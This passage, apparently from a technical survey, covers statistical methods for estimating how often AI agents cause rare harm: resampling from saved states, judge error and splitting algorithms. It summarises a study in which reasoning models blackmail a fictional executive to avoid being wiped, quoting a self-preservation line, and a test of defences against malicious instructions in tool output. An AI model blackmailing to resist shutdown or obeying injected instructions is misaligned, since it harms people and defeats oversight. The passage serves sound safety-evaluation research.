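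The database example reaches both limits. Failures make up 1% of its runs, near misses at level 0.1 make up 9%, and near misses at level 0.5 make up 1%. In general, the number of near misses equals the limit if no run jumps past the level c on its way up. A game in *Random Walks and Electric Networks* shows how this can happen at many levels at once. A gambler wins or loses one penny at a time on a fair coin, and stops at zero or at N pennies. With x pennies, the gambler's chance of reaching N is x/N. If the gambler starts with one penny and aims for 100, this chance moves one percentage point at a time, so it cannot skip a whole percentage point.

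Aldous's data on the 2012 Republican presidential nomination come close to the formula. Of the 16 leading candidates, five had a market price of at least 20 at some point. One was the winner, Mitt Romney, and the other four were near misses at level 0.2. The formula gives four near misses per winner at that level. Aldous found that scarcely more candidates rose and fell in that race than the mathematics predicts, although many commentators thought the number was unusual.

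The next table applies the limit to an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs.

| Level c | Most near misses per failure | Most near misses expected in 1,000 runs | Continuations needed to expect one harmful ending from a state at level c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 99.9 | 1,000 |

Near misses become common only at low levels, where recognizing them takes many continuations. If a run ends in harm with probability p, a tester needs at least about c/p runs to find one near miss at a low level c. The tester also needs roughly 1/c continuations from a state in each run to tell whether its harm probability is near c or near zero. The total is about 1/p continuations, whatever the level, while direct sampling needs about 1/p full runs to find one actual failure. Continuations are shorter than full runs, so they save some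 computation, but saving a lot requires a way to guess, with little computation, which states are worth restarting from.

The limit applies only to near misses defined by harm probability. An agent can skip a required check or get halfway through a simulated attack in every run and still never do harm. If a tester reports 50 near misses at level 0.1 for every failure, over enough runs to rule out chance, their estimates of h are too high.

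Pipping-Gamón and Wyner use the same reasoning to test the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during games. If those probabilities are accurate and change smoothly, the eventual loser should reach a 90% chance of winning in about one game in nine, provided neither team starts above 90%. The figures for 1,832 American football games were consistent with the theory. In 8,261 professional basketball games, the losers' peaks were too high too often, with about 13% of games having peaks that should occur in only 10%. ESPN's basketball model may adjust its probabilities too much in response to events in the game, although delays or rounding in the published figures could also contribute.

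### Failures that no near miss precedes

Suppose a single token decides whether an agent does harm, and the dangerous token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In every run, h stays at 0.0001 until that token and then becomes either 0 or 1, so the agent has no near misses at any level above 0.0001. Restarting it just before the token takes less compute than running the whole task again, but each restart still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in harm.

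Small differences in text can greatly change the probability of harm. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), changing only the punctuation and whitespace around an opening "Okay" raised the rate of harmful responses to unsafe requests from 0.2% to 42.4%. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can largely predict whether a reasoning model will refuse or comply from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. But the prompts included both harmful and benign ones, so the classifier may have succeeded partly by telling them apart. The result therefore doesn't show that h is close to 0 or 1 at the first token for any particular prompt.

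The most detailed measurements of sudden changes come from mathematics, where they track the probability of a correct answer instead of the probability of harm. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 continuations from each token position in solutions by seven small models. They define a cliff as a token at which the probability of success drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. In one solution, this probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32% still reached the right answer.

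Many of the cliffs were real. When Llama-3.1-8B answered grade-school problems wrongly, fresh continuations from just before the first cliff succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% from just after it. But in Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliffs were at tokens the model had chosen with a probability above 99%, where a real drop of more than 0.1 is impossible. The success probability before a token is the average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so choosing a token with 99% of the weight can lower it by at most 0.01. Those cliffs are probably mostly sampling noise. Even if the true success probability stayed at one half, the test would report a cliff about once in 300 tokens.

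The same averaging limits how fast the harm probability h can rise. A token with probability r can multiply h by at most 1/r, so a jump from 0.0001 to 1 requires a token, or an event in the environment, with a probability of at most 0.0001. If a developer's settings removed every token with a probability below 5% before sampling, each token could multiply h by at most 20, and going from 0.0001 to 1 would take at least four tokens. h would pass through intermediate values, but perhaps only for a few tokens in the middle of a command. A tester who saves states only between actions would then see h jump from almost zero to one.

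Checking every token takes a lot of compute, so some researchers search for the important ones. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that splits a solution into segments and keeps subdividing any segment over which the probability of success changes a lot. This method can miss important tokens if the probability rises and falls back within one segment. It could therefore overlook a near miss, in which the probability of harm rises and then falls.

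### Deterministic agents and what counts as the state

If an agent always picks the most likely token, its server's rounding never varies, and its environment has no randomness, only one continuation is possible from each state. The agent's harm probability is then always 0 or 1, so it has no near misses at any probability level, and restarting it only repeats the same run. Even if the probability is 0 throughout one task, the agent may still do harm on the next.

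For a deterministic agent, the probability of harm, h, can lie between 0 and 1 only if something outside the agent varies, such as the customer it is serving. Suppose a deterministic airline agent takes customers at their word, and 1 in 50 customers lies about the booking date. Before the customer writes anything, h is 0.02. Afterwards, h is 1 if the customer lied and 0 otherwise. A tester can therefore measure the 0.02 by drawing a new simulated customer for each run, but not by restarting the agent with the customer's message already in place.

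The sampling temperature matters for the same reason. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looks at prompts that several models answered harmlessly, without refusing, when they always picked the most likely token. At temperature 2.0, far above the usual settings, 0.72% to 1.40% of the responses to these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. To estimate a deployed agent's probability of harm, testers therefore need to restart it with its deployment settings.

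Anyone estimating h also needs to decide which parts of the environment can vary. Lin and colleagues treat the environment's responses as fixed once the agent has chosen its tool calls, so their probabilities reflect only the agent's choices. If a real tool times out once in 100 calls and the agent does something reckless when that happens, a test with fixed responses will put h too low if they leave out the timeout and too high if they include it.

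A state also has to contain everything that affects what comes next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A state that records only that the stove is on and the agent is outside covers both an agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago. Its harm probability is an average that is wrong for both. The paper's system sorts moments in recorded runs into simplified states, estimates how often the agent moves from one to another, and calculates the probability that it will stay safe, which is 1 − h. These estimates depend on which facts the designers include in the states.

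Leaving out an important fact, such as the kind of task, can even reverse the order of the risks. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office tasks. They ranked the states' risk by what data the agent had seen, which tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone. When they pooled all the tasks, an agent in a "mild" state had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% for one in a "critical" state. One reason is that mild states occurred disproportionately in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in all kinds of tasks. In research and communication tasks alone, the chance was 85% from a mild state and 97% from an "elevated" one, the next level up. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every state.

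Dhodapkar and Pishori's model also shows why h needs a definite end point. It has no state in which the agent finishes its task safely, so with unlimited steps every state leads to a violation with probability 1. All states would then count as equally dangerous, so Dhodapkar and Pishori consider only the next few steps. Testers can avoid the problem by ending each run when the task is complete or after a stated number of steps.

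The state can also include too much. If it included the random numbers the software will use to draw future tokens, every agent would look deterministic. The state should include all the results of past events, such as files, elapsed time and earlier messages, but not the random draws that haven't happened yet.

### Summarizing a run in one number

A long run passes through many states, but testers often want a single figure for the whole run. The right figure depends on what they want to know.

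Testers can use the value of h at a fixed step to estimate the failure rate or compare two versions of an agent. Its average over runs is p, and the variance formula above gives its precision. But runs reach their dangerous moments at different times, so testers can instead measure h at a chosen event, such as the first time the agent connects to the live database. The average is still p if the rule for when to measure does not depend on the future, by a theorem that Aldous explains in terms of gambling. For runs in which the event never happens, testers use the final label.

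The average of h over all the steps of a run describes how long the agent stayed in danger of causing harm, which could help a company decide how much of a run a person should watch. But a short emergency barely raises the average. One step at 0.5 in an otherwise safe run of 500 steps gives an average of 0.001. The average is also easy to misread. If an agent spends 50 steps at h = 0.1, every one of those values refers to the same eventual outcome, so the agent has not taken 50 separate risks of 10%.

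The peak shows which runs were near misses and which moments are most worth reading. It does not estimate the failure rate, because nobody can tell that a value is the peak until the run is over. In the database example, the average peak is 0.032, more than three times the failure rate.

Measured peaks are also biased upwards, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose a safe run passes through 20 states, each with a true harm probability of 0.02, and a tester samples ten continuations from each. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 continuations ends in harm, which would make the measured peak at least 0.1, five times the true value. To correct for this, the tester can sample new continuations from the state that seemed most dangerous and base the estimate on those alone.

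## Measuring harm probability by rerunning from saved points

Branching resampling, which estimates a state's harm probability by restarting the agent there, takes six steps:

1. Run the agent on the task as usual, with its deployment settings.
2. Choose the points to restart from, and save the text and the environment at each one.
3. Restore one of the saved states.
4. Let the agent continue to the end of the task. Do this k times, restoring the state each time and using fresh random draws.
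5. Have the judge label each continuation harmful or safe.
6. Divide the number of harmful continuations by k, and calculate an interval that shows how far off the estimate could be.

In the earlier example of the canceled deletion, the agent sent the command in 30 of 100 restarts, which gives an estimated probability of 0.3 with a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.39.

### Where to restart

Testers can save a state after every token, every sentence or every action. In a run with 20 actions, 400 sentences and 10,000 tokens, all evenly spaced, the average continuation covers half of the run. With ten continuations from each saved state, restarting after every action takes about as much compute as 100 full runs, restarting after every sentence takes as much as 2,000, and restarting after every token takes as much as 50,000.

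Actions are also the easiest places to restart from, because an agent affects its environment only through tool calls. Between two calls, the agent changes only the text. Testers can also go through messages that look worrying sentence by sentence, to catch a danger that comes and goes within one message.

### Saving and restoring the environment

A tester can restore a chatbot's earlier state just by cutting off the conversation at the right place. An agent also changes files, installs software and starts programs, and cutting the text doesn't undo any of that. If an agent deleted a database and the tester restored only the text from before the deletion, the database would still be gone. The agent couldn't delete it again, so every continuation might look safe.

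Dong, Du and colleagues explain in *DeltaBox* (2026) that files and running programs have to be restored to the same moment. Restoring only the files may leave a running program relying on file contents that no longer exist, while programs restored without their files may find that those files have since changed.

Dong and colleagues timed several ways of restoring a coding agent. Repeating all its past actions in a fresh environment took about 14 seconds on average. Two existing systems that save a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer) took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds. DeltaBox took about 0.002 seconds because it records only what has changed since the last save. An average step changed about 12% of the agent's program memory and 0.005% of its files.

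Restoring the saved point for 1,000 continuations would take about four hours in total by repeating past actions, 7 to 11 minutes with virtual machines and two seconds with DeltaBox. If the agent needs several minutes for each continuation, virtual machines are fast enough. Repeating past actions is slow, but the more serious problem is that a web search or a tool may return something different the second time.

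*SPROUT* (2026), which trains coding agents on branched runs, describes a simpler method. The system saves the files and the agent's text after every turn. It makes every command finish before the turn ends and forbids background programs, so there is no running program to save. To restore a state, it starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. Because the ban changes the environment, a tester using this method couldn't measure how likely an agent is to leave a harmful program running in the background.

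Restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment. If an agent acts outside the saved environment, testers need to replace the outside services with simulated ones that they can also restore.

### How many continuations to sample

The table gives 95% Jeffreys intervals, a standard choice for small samples. If x of k continuations end in harm, the interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of a Beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and k − x + ½. When x is 0, testers usually set the lower end to 0.

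| Harmful continuations | Estimated h | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 to 0.025 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.3 | 0.22 to 0.39 |

Testers can save compute by sampling a few continuations from every state and more only where the answer is unclear. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robot arms controlled by two AI models. They saved the state every 8 or 10 steps and asked whether the robot still had at least a 50% chance of finishing its task. They sampled four continuations from each state they tested, and 16 where the result was close to 50%. In total they ran 128,340 continuations.

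They used the 25% point of the Beta distribution as their estimate, instead of the raw share of successes, so that a few lucky continuations wouldn't mislead them. Three successes out of four, a raw share of 0.75, gives an estimate of about 0.58. A tester looking for danger should err toward overestimating the risk and use the 75% point for harm. If none of four continuations causes harm, that point is about 0.14, so the tester shouldn't yet conclude that the state's harm probability is below 0.1.

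The small samples worked well for telling which side of the 50% line a state was on. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues went back to 560 states from failed runs and sampled 32 continuations from each, only 9 states changed sides. Four continuations would be much less useful for finding states with a harm probability of 0.01, because such a state would show no harm 96% of the time.

The researchers also checked that restoring worked. Given the same random seed, all 3,000 restored runs they checked repeated the original movements exactly. A stricter test without any noise still revealed that, in tasks with simulated sensor noise, the restored robot was not receiving the same observations as the original. The researchers fixed the software and reran those tasks. Language models are harder to check this way because rounding on the server can change their output. Testers can instead check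 that continuations from ordinary runs end in harm about as often as the ordinary runs do.

The measured probability depends heavily on the conditions after the restart. One of the two models failed 66 times on the harder tasks. Only 14 of those runs included a saved state from which the robot had an estimated 50% chance of success if it simply carried on. When the researchers ran a fixed recovery routine before letting the robot continue, the number rose to 33.

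The measured probabilities also depend on how much randomness the researchers added. This model doesn't choose its movements at random, so they added small random errors, but they didn't calibrate the amount to real robots. Without those errors, none of the 61 failed runs they could check succeeded when continued from a saved point. The time limit matters too. In a preliminary check on the other model, giving continuations a fresh time limit instead of the time left in the original run changed the verdict on 29 of 55 failed runs.

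### Which sentences lead to blackmail

Testers can also use reruns to find which parts of a run make harm more likely. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a fictional scenario adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. An AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. In some runs, the assistant threatens to reveal the affair unless Kyle calls off the wipe.

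The researchers tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. For each model, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail, restarted the model at every sentence of the reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. Another language model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

They then compared the responses when a sentence stayed in place with the responses when the model wrote something with a different meaning there. Their measure of the sentence's importance was

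Σ p′(a) log(p′(a)/p(a))

where p(a) is the probability of response type a with the sentence, p′(a) is its probability without it, and the sum covers all six types. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

When a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea a few lines later, which hides the sentence's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the idea came back, and based a second version of the measure only on continuations in which it never reappeared. All kinds of sentences looked about equally important under the first version, but under the second, sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle with a threat to expose the affair, mattered more than most.

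Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Their average divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. Pinsker's inequality implies that removing such a sentence changed the probability of blackmail by at most about four percentage points on average. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds of resampling.

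This doesn't prove that the models had no drive to preserve themselves. Reruns test the effect of what a model writes, and a motive could influence the model without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding for that reason. They also chose only runs that ended in blackmail, so the experiment shows how blackmail develops but not how often a safe run comes close to it.

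The divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. When there are only two outcomes, a tester can get both by subtracting the harm probability before a sentence from the harm probability after it. Macar and colleagues did this in another experiment, in which a model decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. They sampled only one continuation per sentence, but they used 500 runs for each version of each résumé and averaged over sentences with similar meanings. This takes little compute and shows how a kind of sentence usually shifts the outcome. It reveals very little about any single state, because one continuation can only give an estimate of 0 or 1.

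### Why inserted text has less effect

Researchers often test a sentence's influence by inserting it into the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared this with on-policy replacements, which the tested model produced itself at that point. They tried to discourage blackmail with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

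Inserted sentences mostly changed the rate of blackmail very little, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of on-policy sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 25% to 28% of inserted ones. On-policy sentences changed the model's plan only slightly more often, at 67% compared with 62% to 65%. The larger difference was in how often the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan.

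The researchers' explanation is that an inserted sentence often doesn't fit the reasoning around it, so the model ignores or corrects it. The inserted sentence may also differ in content, since a doubt the model raises itself is more likely to concern the details of its current plan, while a handwritten one may be generic. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

In either case, inserting text can give a misleading estimate of the harm probability in an ordinary run. A sentence the model would almost never write puts it in a state it would almost never reach, where the harm probability may be very different. The same concern applies to partial runs that another model wrote.

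### Searching the tree of possible runs

Because random samples usually miss very rare harm, Lin and colleagues argue that testers should search for harmful runs instead. Their system, BOA, explores the tree of runs that could follow from a prompt.

Within one message, BOA extends the tree in chunks of four tokens, with at most ten alternatives at each point. It samples five short continuations from each new chunk and has a judge score them. It explores widely at first, then favors branches that look dangerous. When a message is complete, the environment carries out any tool call, and BOA starts a new tree from the result. The safety score at each branching point is an average of the scores one step later, calculated by the same rule as h.

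The tree is too large to search completely, so BOA leaves out runs that are too unlikely. The tester chooses a small fraction ε, called the likelihood budget, and a run of n tokens counts only if its probability is at least

τ(n) = ε × L(n)

where L(n) is the average probability of a run's first n tokens, taken over runs that are at least that long. The safety score is

S = (total probability of safe runs above the threshold) / (total probability of all runs above the threshold)

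Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 benchmark prompts. They included some prompts on which every model's most likely run was safe, some on which every model's was unsafe, and some on which the models differed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged a score of 0.53, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 0.52. On the prompts where every model's most likely run was safe, the Llama model still scored only 0.88.

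They also used BOA to compare defenses on seven prompts in which a tool's output contained malicious instructions. For the smallest Llama model, a warning not to trust outside instructions raised the score from 0.40 to 0.83, while a more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33. In the main test, BOA took two to six minutes per prompt and generated 1,100 to 92,900 tokens, depending on the model.

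The safety score S can differ greatly from the probability that the agent stays safe, although the paper describes it as that probability. If the runs above the threshold hold 60% of the total probability and S is 0.95, harmful runs above the threshold hold 3% (5% of 60%). The remaining 40% could be all safe or all harmful, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

The threshold can also exclude most ordinary runs. The average L(n) depends mainly on the few most likely runs, so a typical long run has a much lower probability than the average. Suppose a run contains 100 choices between an option with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3, and every other token is certain. With ε = 0.01, only about 30% of runs would be above the threshold. With 400 such choices, only about 0.2% would be. The excluded runs contain more of the unlikely choices, and Lin and colleagues expect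 rare harm to occur in such runs.

When describing its experiments, the paper defines the score differently, as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. That fraction could greatly exaggerate the danger because BOA searches specifically for harmful runs. Of 100 runs it explores, 90 might be harmful even if ordinary sampling would almost never produce any of them.

The experiments don't show that searching works better than sampling either. Lin and colleagues compared BOA with a single run per prompt, in which the model always picked the most likely token, even though by their estimate BOA generates about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs for most of the models. If an agent fails in 12% of runs on a prompt, 15 ordinary runs have an 85% chance of including at least one failure.

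BOA is more useful for finding examples. It can produce a harmful run that the agent could have generated with its normal settings. The tester can then restart the agent from points along that run to measure how likely the harm was.

### Predicting harm without rerunning

Rerunning an agent takes too long to warn anyone while the agent is working. Several groups instead predict harm from records of earlier runs.

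The simplest predictions come from counting moves between simplified states, as Wang and colleagues do in ProbGuard. In one household task, 184 recorded moves started with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that move is 17%.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a household agent that broke safety rules in 41% of its runs and completed its task in 59%. ProbGuard intervened whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced violations to 14% and completed tasks to 48%. Stopping the agent instead reduced violations to 3%, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks.

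These figures show that the warnings were useful, but not that the probabilities were accurate. In a separate test on self-driving software, which does not use a language model, ProbGuard warned up to 16 seconds ahead with no false alarms at a 30% threshold. At a 50% threshold, it raised false alarms in 75% of safe runs. If the predictions were accurate, false alarms at this threshold could not outnumber violations, so those scenarios would need at least three violations for every four safe runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to errors in their learned model.

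Counting recorded moves is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare harm. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move that its designers consider possible, so that moves missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. If a state has four possible moves and 184 recorded ones, a harmful move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%, which comes from the added count rather than the agent's behavior. The researchers learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. An error of 0.1 is 1,000 times as large as a harm probability of 1 in 10,000.

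Dhodapkar and Pishori used a similar method in SafetyDrift to warn of violations in office tasks. SafetyDrift looks only five steps ahead because its design makes the predicted probability of an eventual violation 100%, even in debugging tasks, where only 3% of runs had one. On 72 test runs, it flagged 95% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 53% of the violations and 38% of the safe runs.

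Most of that success could come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs in the study, a rule that flagged every data-handling and communication task before the agent did anything would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The labels are also crude because the system records which tools an agent used but not what its emails contain, so an agent that removed the sensitive details before sending a summary could still count as a violator.

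A third approach uses the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a text. In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate model read the records of an agent's run, then trained a small network to predict from that model's internal state whether the run would turn out unsafe. The training labels applied only to whole runs, so nobody had to mark the step at which a run became dangerous.

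On one benchmark, TRACES scored 82 at separating unsafe runs from safe ones before they ended. The best competing method scored 63, and chance would score 50. Across four benchmarks and two versions of the system, TRACES raised an early warning in 32% to 62% of unsafe runs.

The scores rank runs by risk, but they are not reliable probabilities. During training, Li and colleagues gave the early steps of unsafe runs little weight, which pushes early scores below the true probability. They also used synthetic records with no working environment, so they couldn't restart an agent to check a score.

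Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did check predictions against reruns, in a separate paper whose system is also called ProbGuard. They studied chatbots' responses to harmful requests. They sampled 16 continuations from each partial response and trained a model to predict the share that would be unsafe, using the chatbot's probabilities for its first few tokens. For one chatbot, the average squared error after ten tokens was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best of 13 other methods. An average squared error of 0.014 means a typical error of about 0.12, which is small enough to distinguish a harm probability of 0.1 from 0.9, but not from 0.001.

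Predictions like these could help a tester choose which states to restart from, where a false alarm wastes only a few continuations. False alarms waste more when they interrupt a working agent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that resetting one of their robots costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. They calculated that even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted fewer than 2% to 3% of successful runs.

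### When the judge makes more mistakes than the agent

All these estimates depend on the judge, and rare harm makes small judging errors important. Let α be the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of safe runs it labels harmful, and let β be the share of harmful runs it misses. The measured failure rate is then

m = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every real failure but also flags 0.1% of the runs that don't fail. A million runs would then produce about 100 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, so the measured failure rate would be about eleven times the true rate.

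Real judges can have much higher false-alarm rates. Huang and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with the labels in a public dataset of chatbot responses. GPT-5 classified 41% of the safe responses as unsafe, and Gemini 3 Pro 39%. A small judge that the researchers trained had a false-alarm rate of 6%. Some of these disagreements may reflect stricter standards on the judges' part or mistakes in the dataset. But at a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even the small judge would raise about 580 false alarms for every real failure.

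In principle, a tester who knows both error rates can correct the result by solving the equation for p:

p = (m − α)/(1 − α − β)

In practice, the tester would need to know α extremely precisely. If α is about 0.1%, estimating it closely enough to find p to within 10% would take about ten million runs already known to be safe.

Branching reduces this problem only in dangerous states. If h is 0.3, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises the estimate only to 0.3007. But if a tester samples 100 continuations from each of 1,000 completely safe states, about 95 of the states will have at least one false alarm and appear to have a harm probability of 0.01 or more. The errors may also cluster, because continuations from one state share the same beginning. If something in that beginning triggers a false alarm, the judge could label every continuation harmful.

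Checking the flagged runs again is usually the easiest remedy. In the example with a million runs, the judge flags only about 1,100, so a person or a more careful model can review them all. If the second check has a false-alarm rate of 1% and its errors are independent of the judge's, about 10 false alarms remain alongside the 100 real failures. The second check can't recover failures that the judge missed, but if the judge missed a fifth of all failures, the estimate would be only a fifth too low. For some harms, testers can avoid most of the problem by having a program check the outcome directly.

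## Splitting promising partial runs to reach very rare harm

If an agent does harm in 1 of 10,000 runs, most runs never come near it, and restarting from points along them almost always leads to another safe ending. Splitting avoids much of this waste by copying the partial runs that look more likely to end in harm. Each copy counts for less than the original, so the estimate is still right on average.

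### Turning one small probability into several larger ones

Suppose a run can end in harm only by passing through certain stages in order. Then

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

where p₁ is the share of runs that reach the first stage, and each later factor is the share of runs at one stage that go on to the next. In the earlier database example, the stages are connecting to the live database, writing the command and sending it, so p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. Measuring each factor takes far fewer runs than measuring a small product directly.

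Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, for simulations of particles passing through a material. Whenever a particle entered a more important region, the simulation replaced it with two copies, each with half the weight, and followed them separately. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) analyzes a version with thresholds. In one example, the rare event is a queue growing very long before it empties. Each time the queue in a simulated run reaches a new threshold, the simulation splits that run into several copies. The estimated probability is the number of runs that reach the last threshold, divided by the number that would have reached it if every run had succeeded.

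Glasserman and colleagues show that if a fraction r of paths get from one threshold to the next, the best number of copies to make of each successful path is about 1/r. If a tenth of paths succeed, making ten copies keeps the number of paths steady. Making 20 copies doubles the number of paths at every threshold, which multiplies it by about a million over 20 thresholds. Making five copies halves it each time, and most simulations run out of paths before the last threshold.

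### An ideal case

Testers can also fix the number of partial runs at each stage. Suppose there are four stages, a run that reaches a stage has a 0.1 probability of completing it, and the tester starts each stage with 1,000 partial runs. About 100 complete the stage, and the tester copies those until there are 1,000 again for the next one. Multiplying the shares that completed each stage gives an estimate of about 0.0001 for the probability of completing all four.

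The relative variance of each share, which is the square of its relative error, is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. For independent estimates, the relative variances roughly add, so the product has a relative variance of about 0.036 and a relative error of about √0.036, or 19%. Direct sampling needs about 278,000 full runs for the same precision. Splitting needs 4,000 partial runs, none longer than a full run, so it reduces the amount of sampling by a factor of at least 69.

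Using more stages, each easier to pass, improves precision up to a point. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the lowest variance that splitting can approach as p² ln(1/p)/n, where n is the number of partial runs per stage. In this example, that variance would mean a relative error of 9.6%.

The calculation assumes that every harmful run passes through all four stages and that the tester can recognize each stage. It also treats the four estimates as independent, although copies of the same partial run share a beginning. The assumption most likely to fail is that all partial runs at a stage are equally likely to reach the next stage, so that it doesn't matter which ones the tester copies.

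Suppose 10% of runs still pass the first stage, but only 1 in 100 of those can end in harm, and the ones that can do so 10% of the time. The failure rate is again 0.0001. Of 1,000 runs, about 100 pass the first stage, and on average only one of those is dangerous. There is a 37% chance that none is, in which case the estimate is zero no matter how many copies the tester makes. Simonnet and Rolland similarly report in *Computing rare events* that the choice of what to measure becomes critical in systems with more than one dimension and little randomness.

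### Letting the simulation choose the stages

Few real tasks come with known stages of equal difficulty. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, point out that people don't always know a system well enough to place the thresholds, and propose an adaptive method. In such methods, the tester gives every partial run a progress score, a number meant to show how far the run has moved towards harm. The tester then sets the next threshold to keep a chosen fraction of the runs, such as the top tenth.

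Engineers who study structural failure use a closely related method called subset simulation, and *Some recent results in rare event estimation* treats the two names as synonyms. In practice, the methods can differ in how they make a copy diverge from its original. A run unfolds over time, so its copy can continue with fresh random draws. A finished object such as a prompt has no later steps to redraw, so testers make small random changes to it and keep only those that leave its score above the threshold. Bernard and colleagues warn that this can take far more evaluations than the number of samples suggests, because every attempted change needs a new evaluation.

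### The Weighted Ensemble algorithm

Liu and colleagues adapted splitting to language models with an algorithm called Weighted Ensemble, which came from simulations of proteins. It keeps a fixed number of partial responses, each with a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. At regular checkpoints it goes through four steps:

1. Extend every partial response by a few tokens, sampled from the original model. The weights stay the same.
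2. Sort the partial responses into bins according to a progress score.
3. Resample each bin. Draw copies from it at random, in proportion to their weights, until the bin has its new number of partial responses. In the experiments, every occupied bin got about the same number.
4. Divide the bin's total weight equally among its new members.

After the last checkpoint, the model finishes the responses, and the estimate is the total weight of the harmful ones.

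Suppose eight partial runs each have a weight of 1/8, and one looks promising, meaning more likely to end in harm. The promising run goes into one bin and the other seven go into another. After resampling, each bin has four runs. The promising bin keeps its total weight of 1/8, so each of its four copies weighs 1/32. The other bin keeps its total weight of 7/8, so each of its four runs weighs 7/32. If two of the promising copies end in harm and nothing else does, the estimate is 2/32, or about 6%. With eight ordinary runs, the lowest estimate above zero would have been 1/8.

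The estimate is right on average because neither extending nor resampling changes the expected total of weight times harm probability. When a partial run continues, its harm probability may rise or fall, but the average over its possible continuations stays the same. When a bin with total weight W is resampled into n new places, a partial run with weight w gets n × w/W copies on average. Each copy weighs W/n, so together they weigh w on average. The total therefore starts at p and stays at p on average until the runs end, when the harm probability is 1 for harmful runs and 0 for safe ones.

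This argument works for any bins, including random ones. *Adaptive multilevel splitting techniques* reports a similar result for adaptive splitting, where the estimate is unbiased whatever the progress score. But with poor bins, individual estimates vary widely. Suppose one of the eight partial runs is certain to end in harm and the other seven are certain to be safe. If the dangerous run gets its own bin, all four copies end in harm and the estimate is always 4/32, the correct value. If a safe run gets that bin instead, the four heavy places are filled from the dangerous run and the six remaining safe runs. The dangerous run is left out 54% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise the estimate is 7/32 or more, and the average across all cases is still 1/8.

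Liu and colleagues derive how much each bin contributes to the variance when the number of partial responses is large. At each checkpoint, a bin contributes

(π²/α) × (U + V)

where π is the probability that an ordinary response falls in the bin, and α is the share of partial responses that the tester assigns to it. V is the variance of the harm probability within the bin, and U is the average variance that the next extension will add. Adding up the contributions, plus the variance from the first extension, and dividing by the number of partial responses gives the variance of the estimate. Good bins group partial responses with similar harm probabilities, which makes V small.

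### How well it worked

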